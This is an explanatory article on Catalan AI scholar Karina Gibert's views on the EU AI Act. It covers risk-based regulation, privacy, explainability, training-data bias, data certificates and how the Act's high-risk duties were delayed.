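# Karina Gibert's views on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

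## Who Karina Gibert is and what the AI Act requires

Karina Gibert is a professor of data science and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), a technical university in Barcelona, and dean of Catalonia's official college of computer engineers. She has advised Catalan, Spanish and European public bodies on AI since 2018, and she writes and speaks, mostly in Catalan and Spanish, about how the law should treat it. She usually discusses the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sets rules for AI systems that companies sell or use in the European Union. Gibert supports such regulation. She also wants more checks on the data AI learns from and more testing before release, and she worries about what the rules cost small European companies.

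### Research and career

Gibert enrolled in computer science at UPC's Barcelona School of Informatics (FIB) at the end of the 1980s. In *AI in Catalonia, a promising ecosystem*, a 2020 article for the Catalan government's magazine IDEES, she counts herself among the students who filled the university's first stable AI research group. According to *Prof. Karina Gibert* (2023), a CV on the University of the Balearic Islands' website, she took a doctorate combining statistics with AI, has taught at UPC since 1990 and became a full professor in November 2018.

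Gibert researches how to extract knowledge from data in a form that helps people make difficult decisions. She has worked on mental health services, personalised diets, gas turbines and the social vulnerability that followed the covid-19 pandemic, and since 1989 she has led the development of KLASS, a data-analysis program. In this field, called decision support, a person makes the decision using a computer's recommendation and needs some idea of the reasons behind it. The field is therefore close to explainability, the ability of an AI system to give reasons for its results that the people concerned can understand. Her views on AI also draw on statistics. When she writes about biased AI, she mostly has a badly drawn sample in mind, and much of what she asks of AI developers is what a statistician would ask of anyone running a survey.

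In October 2017 UPC created a research centre called IDEAI (Intelligent Data Science and Artificial Intelligence). According to FIB's *Karina Gibert, nova directora d'IDEAI* (2021), Gibert was very active in founding the centre, which had 65 permanent researchers, and became its second director on 18 February 2021. The directorship rotates among the centre's research groups, and she no longer holds it. In 2026 the IDEAI-UPC website calls her "ex-directora", but several biographies, including her own university homepage, still call her the director.

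She has been dean of the college of computer engineers since the spring of 2023 (May according to her CV, April according to other biographies). The Catalan Parliament created the college in 2001 to oversee the profession. Before becoming dean, Gibert was its vice-dean for big data and AI and then for equality and ethics. As dean, she represents some of the people who have to build, test and document the systems that the AI Act covers.

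### Advisory roles

The CV, which carries the date 20 September 2023, lists these among her public roles:

| Body | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Catalonia | Expert for the Catalan AI strategy, Catalonia.AI | From October 2018 |
| European Commission | Adviser on the ethics of AI | September 2019 to April 2020 |
| UNE, the Spanish standards body | Delegate of the Catalan college on the AI committee | From December 2019 |
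| Spanish Senate | Expert for a study on regulating new technologies | From February 2021 |
| ISO, the international standards body | Delegate of Spain's council of computer engineers' colleges on the AI committee | From March 2021 |
| SEDIA, Spain's state secretariat for digitalisation and AI | Member of the advisory council on digital legislation | From 2022 |
| Government of Catalonia | Member of the data ethics committee | From 2022 |

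Gibert co-wrote the Catalan AI strategy, which the regional government approved on 18 February 2020, according to Revista IDEES. It set up separate programmes for AI research, innovation and adoption, and an observatory for AI ethics. Her work for the European Commission ended a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and her CV lists no role in drafting it.

Her roles closest to the Act are less prominent. In 2023 she sat on the board that advised SEDIA on the guides for Spain's AI sandbox, according to her UPC homepage, *Karina Gibert*. A sandbox is a trial in which companies test a product, and the rules for it, under a regulator's supervision. The standards committees matter because the Act states its technical requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to European standards, which often draw on ISO's work. A high-risk system that meets the official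 European standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Gibert's biographies list her appointments but do not describe her advice, so it is unknown how much she shaped any standard or guide.

Some of these posts, including the Commission's, have clearly ended. The Senate, UNE and ISO roles were ongoing in September 2023 but may have ended since. DevBcn's 2025 speaker biography, *Full Professor at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya-BarcelonaTech (UPC)*, still lists her as dean and as an adviser to the Catalan and Spanish governments and the European Commission, but doesn't name the advisory posts.

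Gibert's dates on the data ethics committee are the most confusing. Her homepage lists her as a member from 2021 and her CV from 2022, but AOC, the consortium that runs digital services for Catalan public bodies, dates the committee's creation to October 2023 and its second meeting to 24 January 2024. Perhaps she belonged to a preparatory group first. She was certainly a member by February 2024, when Canals introduced her as one in *Com ho fa l'Administració per governar les dades en temps d'IA?* (2024). The committee advises the Catalan government on the ethics of advanced uses of data, with or without AI, according to EIPA's *Data Ethics Committee of the Government of Catalonia*. It probably still exists. Generalitat de Catalunya's *Decret pel qual se suprimeixen diversos òrgans col·legiats de l'Administració* (2025), a draft decree to abolish 59 government bodies, does not include it,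 though the government planned to abolish 96 in all and left the others for later.

In March 2026 the Parliament of Catalonia awarded Gibert its Gold Medal of Honour, partly for "her contribution to the governance of artificial intelligence", as FIB (2026) reported.

### What she has written and said

Gibert has published little on AI law for someone with so many appointments. Her fullest text is Gibert (2024), a three-page Spanish article published in October 2024 in the yearbook of CIDOB, an international affairs institute in Barcelona. It covers six debates about AI: the need for massive data, privacy, bias, AI in public administration, the competitiveness of European companies, and jobs. Most of her views on regulation appear in the discussions of bias and competitiveness. CIDOB also published the article in Catalan, as *La intel·ligència artificial a debat* (2024).

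Her main text on explainable AI is *Intel·ligència Artificial, mite o realitat?* (Gibert, 2020), a Catalan article in the December 2020 issue of the magazine Eines. It appeared four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it can be cited for her views on explanations but not on the Act.

Gibert also made shorter remarks in two interviews from 2025. Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Interview with Karina Gibert, AI and data science specialist* (2025), which the city council published on 5 May, is mainly about work and the shortage of women in technology, and touches on oversight at the end. Calsina (2025), in *We need to turn the education system upside down to its core*, interviewed her in English for the Andorran paper El Periòdic News on 13 January, mostly about schools. When she told Calsina that prohibitions "have never led to good results", she was advising parents about children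 who do their homework with ChatGPT, not commenting on the AI Act's bans.

The remaining sources need some care. *La intel·ligència artificial a Catalunya* (Gibert Oliveras, 2024), a Catalan report published in April 2024 for the government's business agency ACCIÓ, has a chapter on ethics and regulation, but it credits the innovation centre CIDAI alongside her, so a given sentence may not be hers. *Intel·ligència Artificial Impacte Social i riscos democràtics* (Gibert, 2025) is a Catalan article on AI's social impact and democratic risks for the journal Astrolabio. The conversation that Canals announced in February 2024 is a video of nearly 19 minutes about how public bodies govern data.

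Most of this material is in Catalan or Spanish, so English versions of it are translations, and the city council's English interview is probably one too. Subtle differences in their wording shouldn't be given much weight.

### How the AI Act works

The European Union's *Reglament (UE) 2024/1689 del Parlament Europeu i del Consell* (2024), the unofficial Catalan translation of the AI Act, sets out two aims in its preamble. The first is a single set of rules so that AI products can move freely between member states, and the second is a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules also bind foreign companies that put their AI systems on the European market.

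The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates it from ordinary software, so the definition covers a program that has learned from past loans which applicants tend to repay, but not a payroll program that applies a tax table typed in by its programmers. The Act covers more than machine learning, because its preamble also includes systems that reason from knowledge in coded or symbolic form. An expert system, in which engineers write down a doctor's rules and the program chains them into a diagnosis, can qualify even though people wrote every rule.

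What the law then demands depends on how much harm a use could do. This is the risk-based approach, which the Commission usually presents as four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans a short list of practices. One is social scoring, where someone rates people on their behaviour and the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.
- **High risk.** The Act allows the system only if it meets a set of requirements. A bank's program for judging whether a person is creditworthy is an example.
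- **Limited risk.** The main duty is openness. A chatbot has to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds no specific requirements for something like a spam filter.

Most of the Act is about the second level. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the sensitive areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. A system in one of those areas is not counted as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, unless it profiles people. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic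 logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security.

People's distrust of an AI system doesn't always match the harm it could do. In the CIDOB article, Gibert contrasts dynamic pricing, in which a shop's software changes prices through the day to maximise sales, with software that finds tumours no human eye can see. She writes that people distrust the first and place their hopes in the second. The Act nearly reverses that order. Tumour detection will normally be high-risk because a mistake can cost a life, while ordinary retail pricing isn't on the high-risk list.

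The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, because one model has thousands of uses and doesn't fit a scheme that sorts systems by use. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations, its developers must also test it for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

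### Who carries the duties, and from when

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority; private, non-professional use doesn't count. If a company sells tumour-detection software to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

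The provider of a high-risk system does most of the work. It must meet the requirements and show this in a conformity assessment before the sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A deployer can become the provider. For example, a hospital that substantially modified the software, or put its own name on it, would take on the provider's duties.

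National authorities supervise most AI systems, and Spain has created a dedicated agency, AESIA. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models and has set up an AI Office to do so. Fines for banned practices go up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for most other breaches up to 15 million euros or 3%. Small firms get more lenient terms.

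The 2024 text brought the duties in by stages:

- **2 February 2025:** the bans.
- **2 August 2025:** the rules for new general-purpose models, the supervisory bodies and most of the penalties.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and hiring.
- **2 August 2027:** the rules for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices.

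Gibert wrote in the CIDOB article that the Act had to be fully in place in 2026. That was true of most of it, but medical AI, one of her fields, had until 2027 under the original timetable. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties through a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus.

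## Why she wants AI regulated and where she finds the Act insufficient

Gibert's argument for regulation in the CIDOB article starts from her contrast between dynamic pricing and tumour detection. She calls such advances "ambivalent" because both types of program analyse data, and people trust or distrust the purpose. She thinks we need to find out where our data go and how others use them, and decide which uses we want in future. She presents the AI Act as the EU's way of doing this.

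The Act mostly sorts AI systems by use. If purpose is what matters, a law on machine learning as such would be a poor tool, because it would treat the tumour detector and the pricing program alike. *Q&A Sessió*, a set of answers that ACCIÓ, the Catalan government's business agency, gave companies in November 2025, addresses a question about AI that uses data from production processes and sometimes from the workers involved. It says that everything depends on the use. Predictive AI is high-risk if it judges whether a person can repay a loan or how well an employee performs. If it predicts who will commit a crime, the Act may ban it, depending on the data.

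In her 2025 interview with Ajuntament de Barcelona, Gibert said that the risks are "not inherent to AI itself" but come from those who create, manage and use it. She also said that we cannot launch tools that violate fundamental rights "without oversight", presumably meaning that oversight should keep such tools off the market.

This approach fits general-purpose models less well. In *Is feminist AI possible?*, published in the Catalan newspaper Ara on 7 March 2026, the technology lawyer Tatiana Caldas Löttiger said that generative AI causes harms nobody had considered, and asked who decides whether they are high or low risk. Gibert doesn't raise this objection, and her CIDOB article doesn't mention generative AI. In the Barcelona interview, she complained that ChatGPT uses vast amounts of energy and water and so can't be there "for everyone to play with". The Act does little about this.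 It requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model consumes, but doesn't limit the amount.

### Privacy before and after the rules

Her other reason for regulating AI is what companies did when the industry first expanded without regulation. She writes in the CIDOB article that they collected personal data indiscriminately, used it to build models, and targeted people with personalised marketing that bordered on manipulation. She says they treated sensitive business data the same way.

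Her account of the harm is fair, but more law was already in place than she suggests. Spain has had a data protection law since 1992, and the EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995, well before online advertising became a large business. Companies collected the data anyway, so the episode is evidence of weak enforcement at least as much as of missing rules, and a new law doesn't fix weak enforcement by itself.

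She also overstates the present rules. According to Gibert, Spain's 2018 data protection law, which supplements the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already prohibits facial recognition and any other use of personal data without consent, as well as scraping, the automatic copying of data from websites. But consent is only one of six legal grounds in the GDPR. An electricity company, for example, can use a customer's data to send a bill without consent because the two have a contract. Scraping isn't illegal in itself. The AI Act comes closer to what she describes, since Article 5 bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage.

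Gibert is more convincing about two gaps she finds in this protection. One is that, she says, organisations still rarely put into practice the right to be forgotten, which is the right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances. She doesn't explain why, but AI makes erasure technically difficult. A company can delete a person's record from a database fairly easily, whereas a model that has learned from the record keeps whatever it learned unless the company retrains or alters the model.

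The other gap is protection against re-identification, which means working out whose data a record contains after the names have been removed. Gibert writes that the guarantee against this is still not well defined, and gives the example of someone crossing health data with housing data. Suppose a hospital releases diagnoses with only each patient's age, sex and district. If a housing register shows that only one 91-year-old man lives in a district, anyone with both files can find his diagnosis. Removing the names doesn't prevent this, and the hospital can't know which other files people will hold in ten years. Gibert faced the same problem in a study of social vulnerability during the pandemic, published with Xavier Angerri in 2021, which had to protect participants who belonged to small minority groups because they are the easiest to identify.

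The AI Act fills neither gap. Gibert says it evolved from the data protection strategy that the EU launched in 2016, but most of it has a different legal origin. The Act's preamble places the rules for high-risk systems within the existing EU framework for product safety. It relies on the treaty article on data protection only for certain rules on police use of AI, such as remote biometric identification. The Act leaves people's existing data rights unchanged, so someone who wants an AI company to erase their data still has to use the GDPR.

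Gibert also wants organisations to collect less data. She asks whether a smartwatch needs to record its owner's temperature every five seconds when fevers account for very few of the year's readings. Storing all the normal readings adds no information, and it uses computing time, cloud space and energy "that we cannot afford". She wants "data economy" policies, which would find ways to represent data without the uninformative readings while keeping it just as useful. The GDPR already limits personal data to what a purpose requires, but her argument is more about saving resources, so it would apply equally to non-personal data, such as readings from a sensor in a gas turbine.

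### Her examples under the Act

The table matches Gibert's examples to the Act's articles, which she doesn't do herself, and gives the dates that apply since the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable.

| Use she mentions | What the Act does | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social credit | Bans it if the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Article 5(1)(c) | 2 February 2025 |
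| A life insurer's use of psychological profiles | Makes it high-risk if it sets prices or assesses risk; may ban it in some cases | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 5(c) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in social services and benefits | Makes it high-risk if public bodies use it to decide who is eligible | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 5(a) | 2 December 2027 |
| Tumour detection | Makes it high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
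| Dynamic pricing | Sets no specific duties in ordinary retail | None | None |

Social credit is the clearest case. Gibert cites the Chinese system, which is a patchwork of official blacklists and local trials rather than a single national score. The EU ban covers companies as well as governments. Under the Act, bad treatment is unrelated if it happens in a different setting from the one the data came from.

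Gibert objects that American companies may legally build psychological profiles from people's digital footprints and sell them to, for example, "our life insurance company". In Europe, the GDPR mainly governs building and selling the profile. The AI Act applies when an insurer feeds the profile into a program that sets premiums. That program is high-risk, and it can't use the exemption for minor tasks because it profiles people. It may even be illegal. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans describe a similar case as prohibited social scoring, in which a life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank.

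In the Barcelona interview, Gibert mentioned models that assess whether someone will be a good customer for a mortgage or for health, car or home insurance. The Act classifies programs that judge creditworthiness or price health insurance as high-risk. Its high-risk list leaves out programs that price car or home insurance, though they may use much the same data and methods.

Dynamic pricing would fall under Article 5 only if a shop's program exploited people's age, disability or poverty in a way likely to cause them significant harm, and ordinary price changes don't meet that test. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price for them. That duty doesn't cover the pricing Gibert describes, which simply follows demand through the day.

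In the CIDOB article and the interviews, Gibert doesn't discuss the Act's four risk levels or say whether it draws the lines in the right places. The explanation of the levels in the Ara article comes from the newspaper and from Caroline König, an AI engineer at UPC, who contrasts an app that recommends books with one that advises doctors. Gibert's own comments on the Act are favourable but general. She attributes its slow passage to the guarantees it had to meet, and writes that "fortunately" Europe leads the effort to prevent practices such as social credit and the trade in profiles. Her argument about uses points towards a risk-based law, so she probably agrees with the Act's method.

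### "Legal AI that isn't entirely ethical"

Her most direct criticism is in the same Ara article. "Right now, we're at a stalemate, in the rollout of the law," she said, and added that there can still be "legal AI that isn't entirely ethical".

The word "still" suggests that she was talking about timing. In March 2026 the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so a company could sell a hiring program without checking its training data for bias and not break the Act. It might well have broken other laws, since discrimination in hiring was already illegal and the GDPR already applied. If she meant timing, the gap between what is legal and what is ethical narrows as the requirements take effect.

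She may also have meant that the gap is more lasting, because a law sets a minimum and ethics requires more. Her examples support this reading better than the remark itself does. Dynamic pricing and chatbots' energy use will be just as legal when every article of the Act applies, so the rollout won't settle whether the ethical objections to them are right.

The word "stalemate" is probably a translator's, since the quotation comes from Ara's English edition. If Gibert said *impàs*, which means a deadlock in Catalan but can loosely mean a pause, she may have meant only that everyone was waiting.

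Companies certainly were waiting. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards that companies would rely on were late. When Gibert spoke, the duties were due to start in August, but it was unclear whether they would. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit now have until 2 December 2027, and those in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. These dates are 16 and 12 months later, respectively, than the 2024 text required. Ara's own statement that the rollout had been postponed and should finish in August 2027 is out of date, and August 2027 was already the final date in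 the original schedule.

Gibert was right about the high-risk duties, which have been delayed further since she spoke, but wrong if she meant the whole Act. When she spoke, the bans had applied for more than a year and the rules for new general-purpose models for seven months. The Omnibus also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying" (December 2026).

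Duties can also change behaviour before they apply. König told Ara that four years earlier developers had aimed for the most accurate model and paid no attention to whether it discriminated, "because it wasn't mandatory". She now leads the development of Permepsy, a platform that uses predictions to personalise the psychological treatment of psychosis. It counts as high-risk, so her team has to make sure it doesn't discriminate and can't share it freely until it has been validated as safe. This is one researcher's account of a university project with a hospital partner. A small company with less money may well prefer to wait until the duties apply.

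### Enforcement in Spain

It is unclear whether Spain can punish anyone under the Act. According to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026), AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to 35 million euros. But ACCIÓ told companies in November 2025 that AESIA still had no rules setting out its system of penalties and no budget of its own.

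Both can be partly right. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025, which is probably what El Plural is referring to. But that chapter sets maximum fines and leaves each country to set its own rules for imposing them. Spain's government approved a draft law for this purpose on 11 March 2025. Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular Para Innovar?*, says it looks like the AI Act copied into a national law. The draft moved slowly. In June 2026, MuyPymes' *El Gobierno pone orden en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) still described a new AI law as something the government wanted. Until such a law is in force, a company that AESIA fined would have good grounds to challenge the penalty.

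Even with full powers, AESIA could not yet do much about most of Gibert's examples. It could act against a company for social scoring, because that ban already applies. The high-risk requirements don't apply to life insurers until 2027 or to makers of tumour detectors until 2028, so AESIA could not yet fine them for failing to comply. Until then, patients depend on medical device law, and insurance customers on data protection and insurance law.

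### Assistants and autonomous systems

Gibert also favours a limit on AI that goes beyond the Act, although she presents it as European policy. In the CIDOB article's discussion of jobs, she writes that the first principle of the European model of AI ethics is that AI should have no agency, and that developers should make intelligent assistants rather than fully autonomous systems. By agency she seems to mean the power to decide and act alone.

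The European model is most likely the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in April 2019. Gibert cites them in her 2025 article for Astrolabio. The first of their seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". "Agency" here means people's agency, so users should understand an AI system well enough to make their own informed decisions about it. The guidelines describe forms of oversight ranging from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who only monitors the system or decides when to use it. They don't rule out autonomous systems, but they call for more testing and stricter governance where people have less control.

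Her reading is still close to the spirit of the guidelines, which also state that AI should complement and empower people, support them at work and help create meaningful jobs. That is more or less her argument about assistants. But the guidelines require only that people keep their agency, which is a weaker demand than requiring that AI have none.

The Act is weaker still. Its preamble describes AI as a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being, and states that the rules should take the 2019 guidelines into account. It also explains that AI systems have different levels of autonomy and can work without human intervention, so the law assumes the existence of the kind of system Gibert would rather avoid. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits,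 watch for the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Nobody has to approve each decision, except in special cases such as remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 doesn't apply outside the high-risk category, so an AI agent can legally book someone's travel without asking at each step.

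It is also not always clear what counts as an assistant. In the interview with Ajuntament de Barcelona, Gibert compared AI to a washing machine, which takes over the heavy work, and imagined a factory worker who only has to supervise the alerts from a machine that detects faults better than he does. His job is easier, but he never sees the faults the machine misses, so the machine alone decides on those items, even if we call it an assistant.

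The same difficulty is more serious in tumour detection. If a program detects a tumour that no human eye can see, a radiologist can't confirm it by looking at the scan again. She can order a biopsy or another scan, or check the program's explanation, if it provides one. When the program detects nothing, she has no particular reason to do any of these. A human makes the final decision in both cases, as Article 14 requires, but has much less to base it on than the word "assistant" implies.

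### What she leaves to education

Gibert doesn't expect the law to be enough on its own. When Ara asked whether a feminist AI is possible, she said it clearly is, but that "society must consume it". Even if a developer builds a fairer product and the law allows or requires it, people may still choose another one. She wants to raise awareness among everyone involved with AI, including those who invent, sell, buy and use it, and has complained that schools don't teach about its impact.

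She told Calsina that parents should therefore teach children how to use ChatGPT for homework instead of forbidding it. Children should study the answer until they understand it, then try the problem without looking, and check the AI's claims against other sources. She also said schools should change how they assess pupils, for instance by having them present their work and defend what they chose to include. This advice is compatible with her support for the AI Act, because a regulator can inspect an insurance company, but a school can't realistically keep teenagers away from a free chatbot.

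The Catalan AI strategy that she helped write led to a free online introductory course on AI for adults, which is also the basis for training in companies. Article 4 of the Act's 2024 text is more limited. It requires providers and deployers to make sure that their staff know enough about the AI they work with, but it doesn't cover schoolchildren or the general public.

Some of her hopes depend more on employers and governments than on teaching. She wants companies to use the time AI saves to make work less stressful, not to dismiss people. The Act doesn't change employment law, so that choice remains with companies, unions and national parliaments. In the CIDOB article, she argues that in public administration the government first has to change how citizens see it, by acting more visibly as a guarantor of their welfare and less as an inspector. Even if a benefits office met every requirement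 for high-risk systems, people might still be afraid to apply.

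## Explanations, data certificates and responsibility

Gibert was calling for AI that can explain its results before the AI Act existed. In her December 2020 article for Eines, she traces the inability of some systems to do this to a split that goes back to the field's beginnings. Symbolic AI tries to solve problems the way a person would. Its programs reason by formal logic, so they can list the steps that led to a result. The other branch, which she calls connectionist or subsymbolic AI, aims for results like a person's, with little regard for the method. It includes artificial neural networks, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another and adjust their connections until the output fits the examples, without anyone writing down rules. She says it is practically impossible to understand how such a network reached a prediction, which makes it a black-box model.

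Symbolic AI produces good explanations of its results but can't solve very large problems quickly, while neural networks solve complicated problems fast and well but provide no explanations. In her interview with Ajuntament de Barcelona, Gibert gave another reason why symbolic AI stalled in the late 1980s. Engineers had to ask doctors and mechanics how they made a diagnosis, but the experts couldn't put much of it into words because they applied their experience unconsciously. With machine learning, engineers could avoid this problem by asking for past cases instead.

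Real programs don't fit this division neatly. Gibert's example of the results-first approach is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov in 1996, but Deep Blue wasn't a neural network. It searched huge numbers of positions and scored them by criteria that its engineers had largely chosen. An engineer could in principle trace each step, but nobody could follow them all, so the number of steps alone can make a program a black box in practice. Gibert also notes that some machine-learning methods scale less well than neural networks but are often easier to explain. A small decision tree, for example, is learned from data but can be read as a short list of questions.

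### Which results need reasons

Gibert writes that if a program wrongly recommends Star Wars, we can choose not to watch the film, so it hardly matters how the program chose. But when a program tells a mayor to pave one street and not another, she thinks it starts to become essential that the program also explain why. She doesn't say why the two cases differ, but presumably the mayor has to defend the choice to the people on the other street. In the same article she mentions programs that decide whether a bank will finance someone's flat, and whether a neighbour's scan calls for urgent cancer treatment.

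Gibert concludes that AI that supports decisions needs explainable models, which justify their results in a way people can understand. She also wants users to know what data an application uses and which of their rights it might violate, so they can choose how to deal with it.

Her two accounts are in slight tension. If doctors can't fully explain how they recognise a disease, it seems odd to demand more of a program. Gibert doesn't address this, but her use of the word "justify" suggests an answer. A doctor can still give reasons that a colleague can check against the patient, even if those reasons don't match the doctor's actual thinking. Similarly, the mayor needs a reason his staff can verify, such as "this street carries the most buses and has the oldest surface", rather than a record of the calculation.

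### Bias as malpractice

Gibert wrote in Eines that data are often biased by construction, that nobody yet had solid criteria for measuring this bias, and that predictions inevitably perpetuate it. In a later article for CIDOB, she attributes the bias to what she calls widespread malpractice. Developers take the first dataset within reach instead of designing a sample, which means deciding in advance which people the data must include and in what proportions. They also invest too little in validation, the testing of a trained model before use.

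She gives the example of a company that has only white men on its staff and builds an application from their data. It will work badly for other groups, such as older Black women. (The age comes from the Catalan version that CIDOB (2024) published. The Spanish text has *grandes*, "large", which looks like a translation slip.)

In the Barcelona interview she added two cases. She said that banks' credit algorithms have systematically rejected women entrepreneurs because the historical data came exclusively from men, and that video-call programs cut off women's eyes and ears because they learned mostly from photos of young white men. She gave no source for either claim, and "exclusively" may be an overstatement. Good evidence supports the general point about faces. In her 2025 article for Astrolabio, Gibert cites *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial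 programs that classified faces by gender. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Bias is harder to correct in credit data than in face data, because credit records contain past decisions as well as people. If loan officers used to reject good applications from women, a model trained on a representative sample of their decisions would learn to do the same. Better sampling would not correct this bias, though it does help when people are missing from the data. In *La gobernanza de datos y de IA como herramientas*, Chaveli Donet identifies ways bias can enter at each stage of an AI system's life.

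Gibert also blames the teams that build AI. She told Ara that white men have trained AI so far, and that nobody raised the alarm when a set of two million photos showed only men. She told Calsina that the lack of women in design teams limits how well AI works. By her figures, women make up only 9% of technology professionals in Catalonia, excluding jobs such as marketing and customer service. She infers that an organisation with fewer than ten specialists produces technology without a female perspective. At that rate, a team of ten would have about one woman on average, but if companies hired at random from that workforce, 39% of ten-person teams would still have none.

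*Qui hi ha darrere de la intel·ligència artificial a Catalunya?* (Castilla, 2024) supports the general picture, though not the idea that the teams are all male. The study examined more than 200 Catalan company websites and found that 80.6% of the people working in AI companies were men and 19.3% were women. It relied on names and photographs, and many companies don't list their staff. Women held 95% of the marketing and administrative posts, so their share of the technical jobs is probably lower than 19.3%. In research groups, women's share was 27.3%.

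Gibert has worked on this gap for years, and *Building a Territorial Working Group to Reduce Gender Gap* (Gibert and Valls, 2022) is about organising against it. She told the city council that equal teams in every phase of design are the clear solution to biased AI. That is a good reason to hire women, but it is a weaker remedy for bias than the one in her CIDOB article. A woman on the team may notice the missing photos sooner, but a mixed team might still miss them if it never counted, and a team of men would notice them if it did. A regulator can also check a sample far more easily than a team's perspective.

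### What a data certificate would reveal

To make the data visible, Gibert proposes certificates that would guarantee the composition of an AI's training data and inform people about it, as labels do for processed food and medicines. Researchers had suggested similar things before, including a "dataset nutrition label" in 2018. She describes hers in only a few lines, so part of the following is inference:

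1. The developer records what the model learned from. For a medical program, this could be the number of patients by sex, age and country.
2. Someone confirms the record. "Guarantee" suggests an outside check, but she doesn't name a body to do it.
3. A buyer, such as a hospital, compares the record with its own patients. Gibert says the certificate would help show whether the data represent the population on which the AI operates. The answer can differ between two hospitals that buy the same program.
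4. If the two don't match, the buyer asks for more tests, limits the use or chooses another product.

To illustrate what this could reveal, suppose a developer trains a model on data from 900 men and 100 women, and the model is right for 97% of men and 70% of women. Suppose also that the test set has the same mix, since developers often set aside part of their own data for testing.

| Per 1,000 people | Errors among men | Errors among women | Overall accuracy |
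|---|---|---|---|
| Test set: 900 men, 100 women | 27 | 30 | 94.3% |
| Clinic: 500 men, 500 women | 15 | 150 | 83.5% |

The developer can honestly advertise 94.3% accuracy, but the clinic will get nearly three times as many errors as that figure implies, and most of them will affect women. The certificate would show that only a tenth of the data came from women, which gives the clinic a reason to ask for their results separately, but it wouldn't show the 70% accuracy for women. Even the separate results would be imprecise, because with only 100 women in the test, the true figure could easily be 61% or 79%. Gibert's demand for more testing therefore matters at least as much as the certificate.

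Gibert's example of older Black women raises a further difficulty. A dataset can be half women, a fifth Black and a fifth elderly and still contain no older Black women. A certificate that listed only these totals would not show the gap. Listing every combination of two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups would take 60 entries, which few buyers would read.

### How far the Act goes

Five articles of the Act relate to these demands. The European Commission's *Article 10*, *Article 13* and *Article 86* give the text of those articles after the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the new dates for the rule on accuracy.

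| Article | What it requires | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, checked for bias | Providers of high-risk systems |
| 13 | Instructions on accuracy, limits and, when appropriate, the data | Providers of high-risk systems, for deployers |
| 15 | Appropriate and consistent accuracy, robustness and security | Providers of high-risk systems |
| 50 | Notice that people are dealing with AI or AI-made content | Providers and deployers of certain systems |
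| 86 | An explanation of some decisions | Deployers, for the people affected |

Article 10 comes close to Gibert's sample design. Providers of high-risk systems must examine where the data came from, what it is supposed to measure, which biases it may contain and what is missing. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used. But the article doesn't prescribe a sampling method, and "sufficiently representative" could mean many things.

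European standards are supposed to make such phrases more precise. Davenport, the convenor of one of the working groups involved, presented Article 10 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). Until the standards arrive, Spanish companies can use AESIA's non-binding guide to data governance, which came out of the Spanish sandbox. Gibert sat on the board that advised on the sandbox's guides, so this may be the closest she has come to shaping how companies apply the Act.

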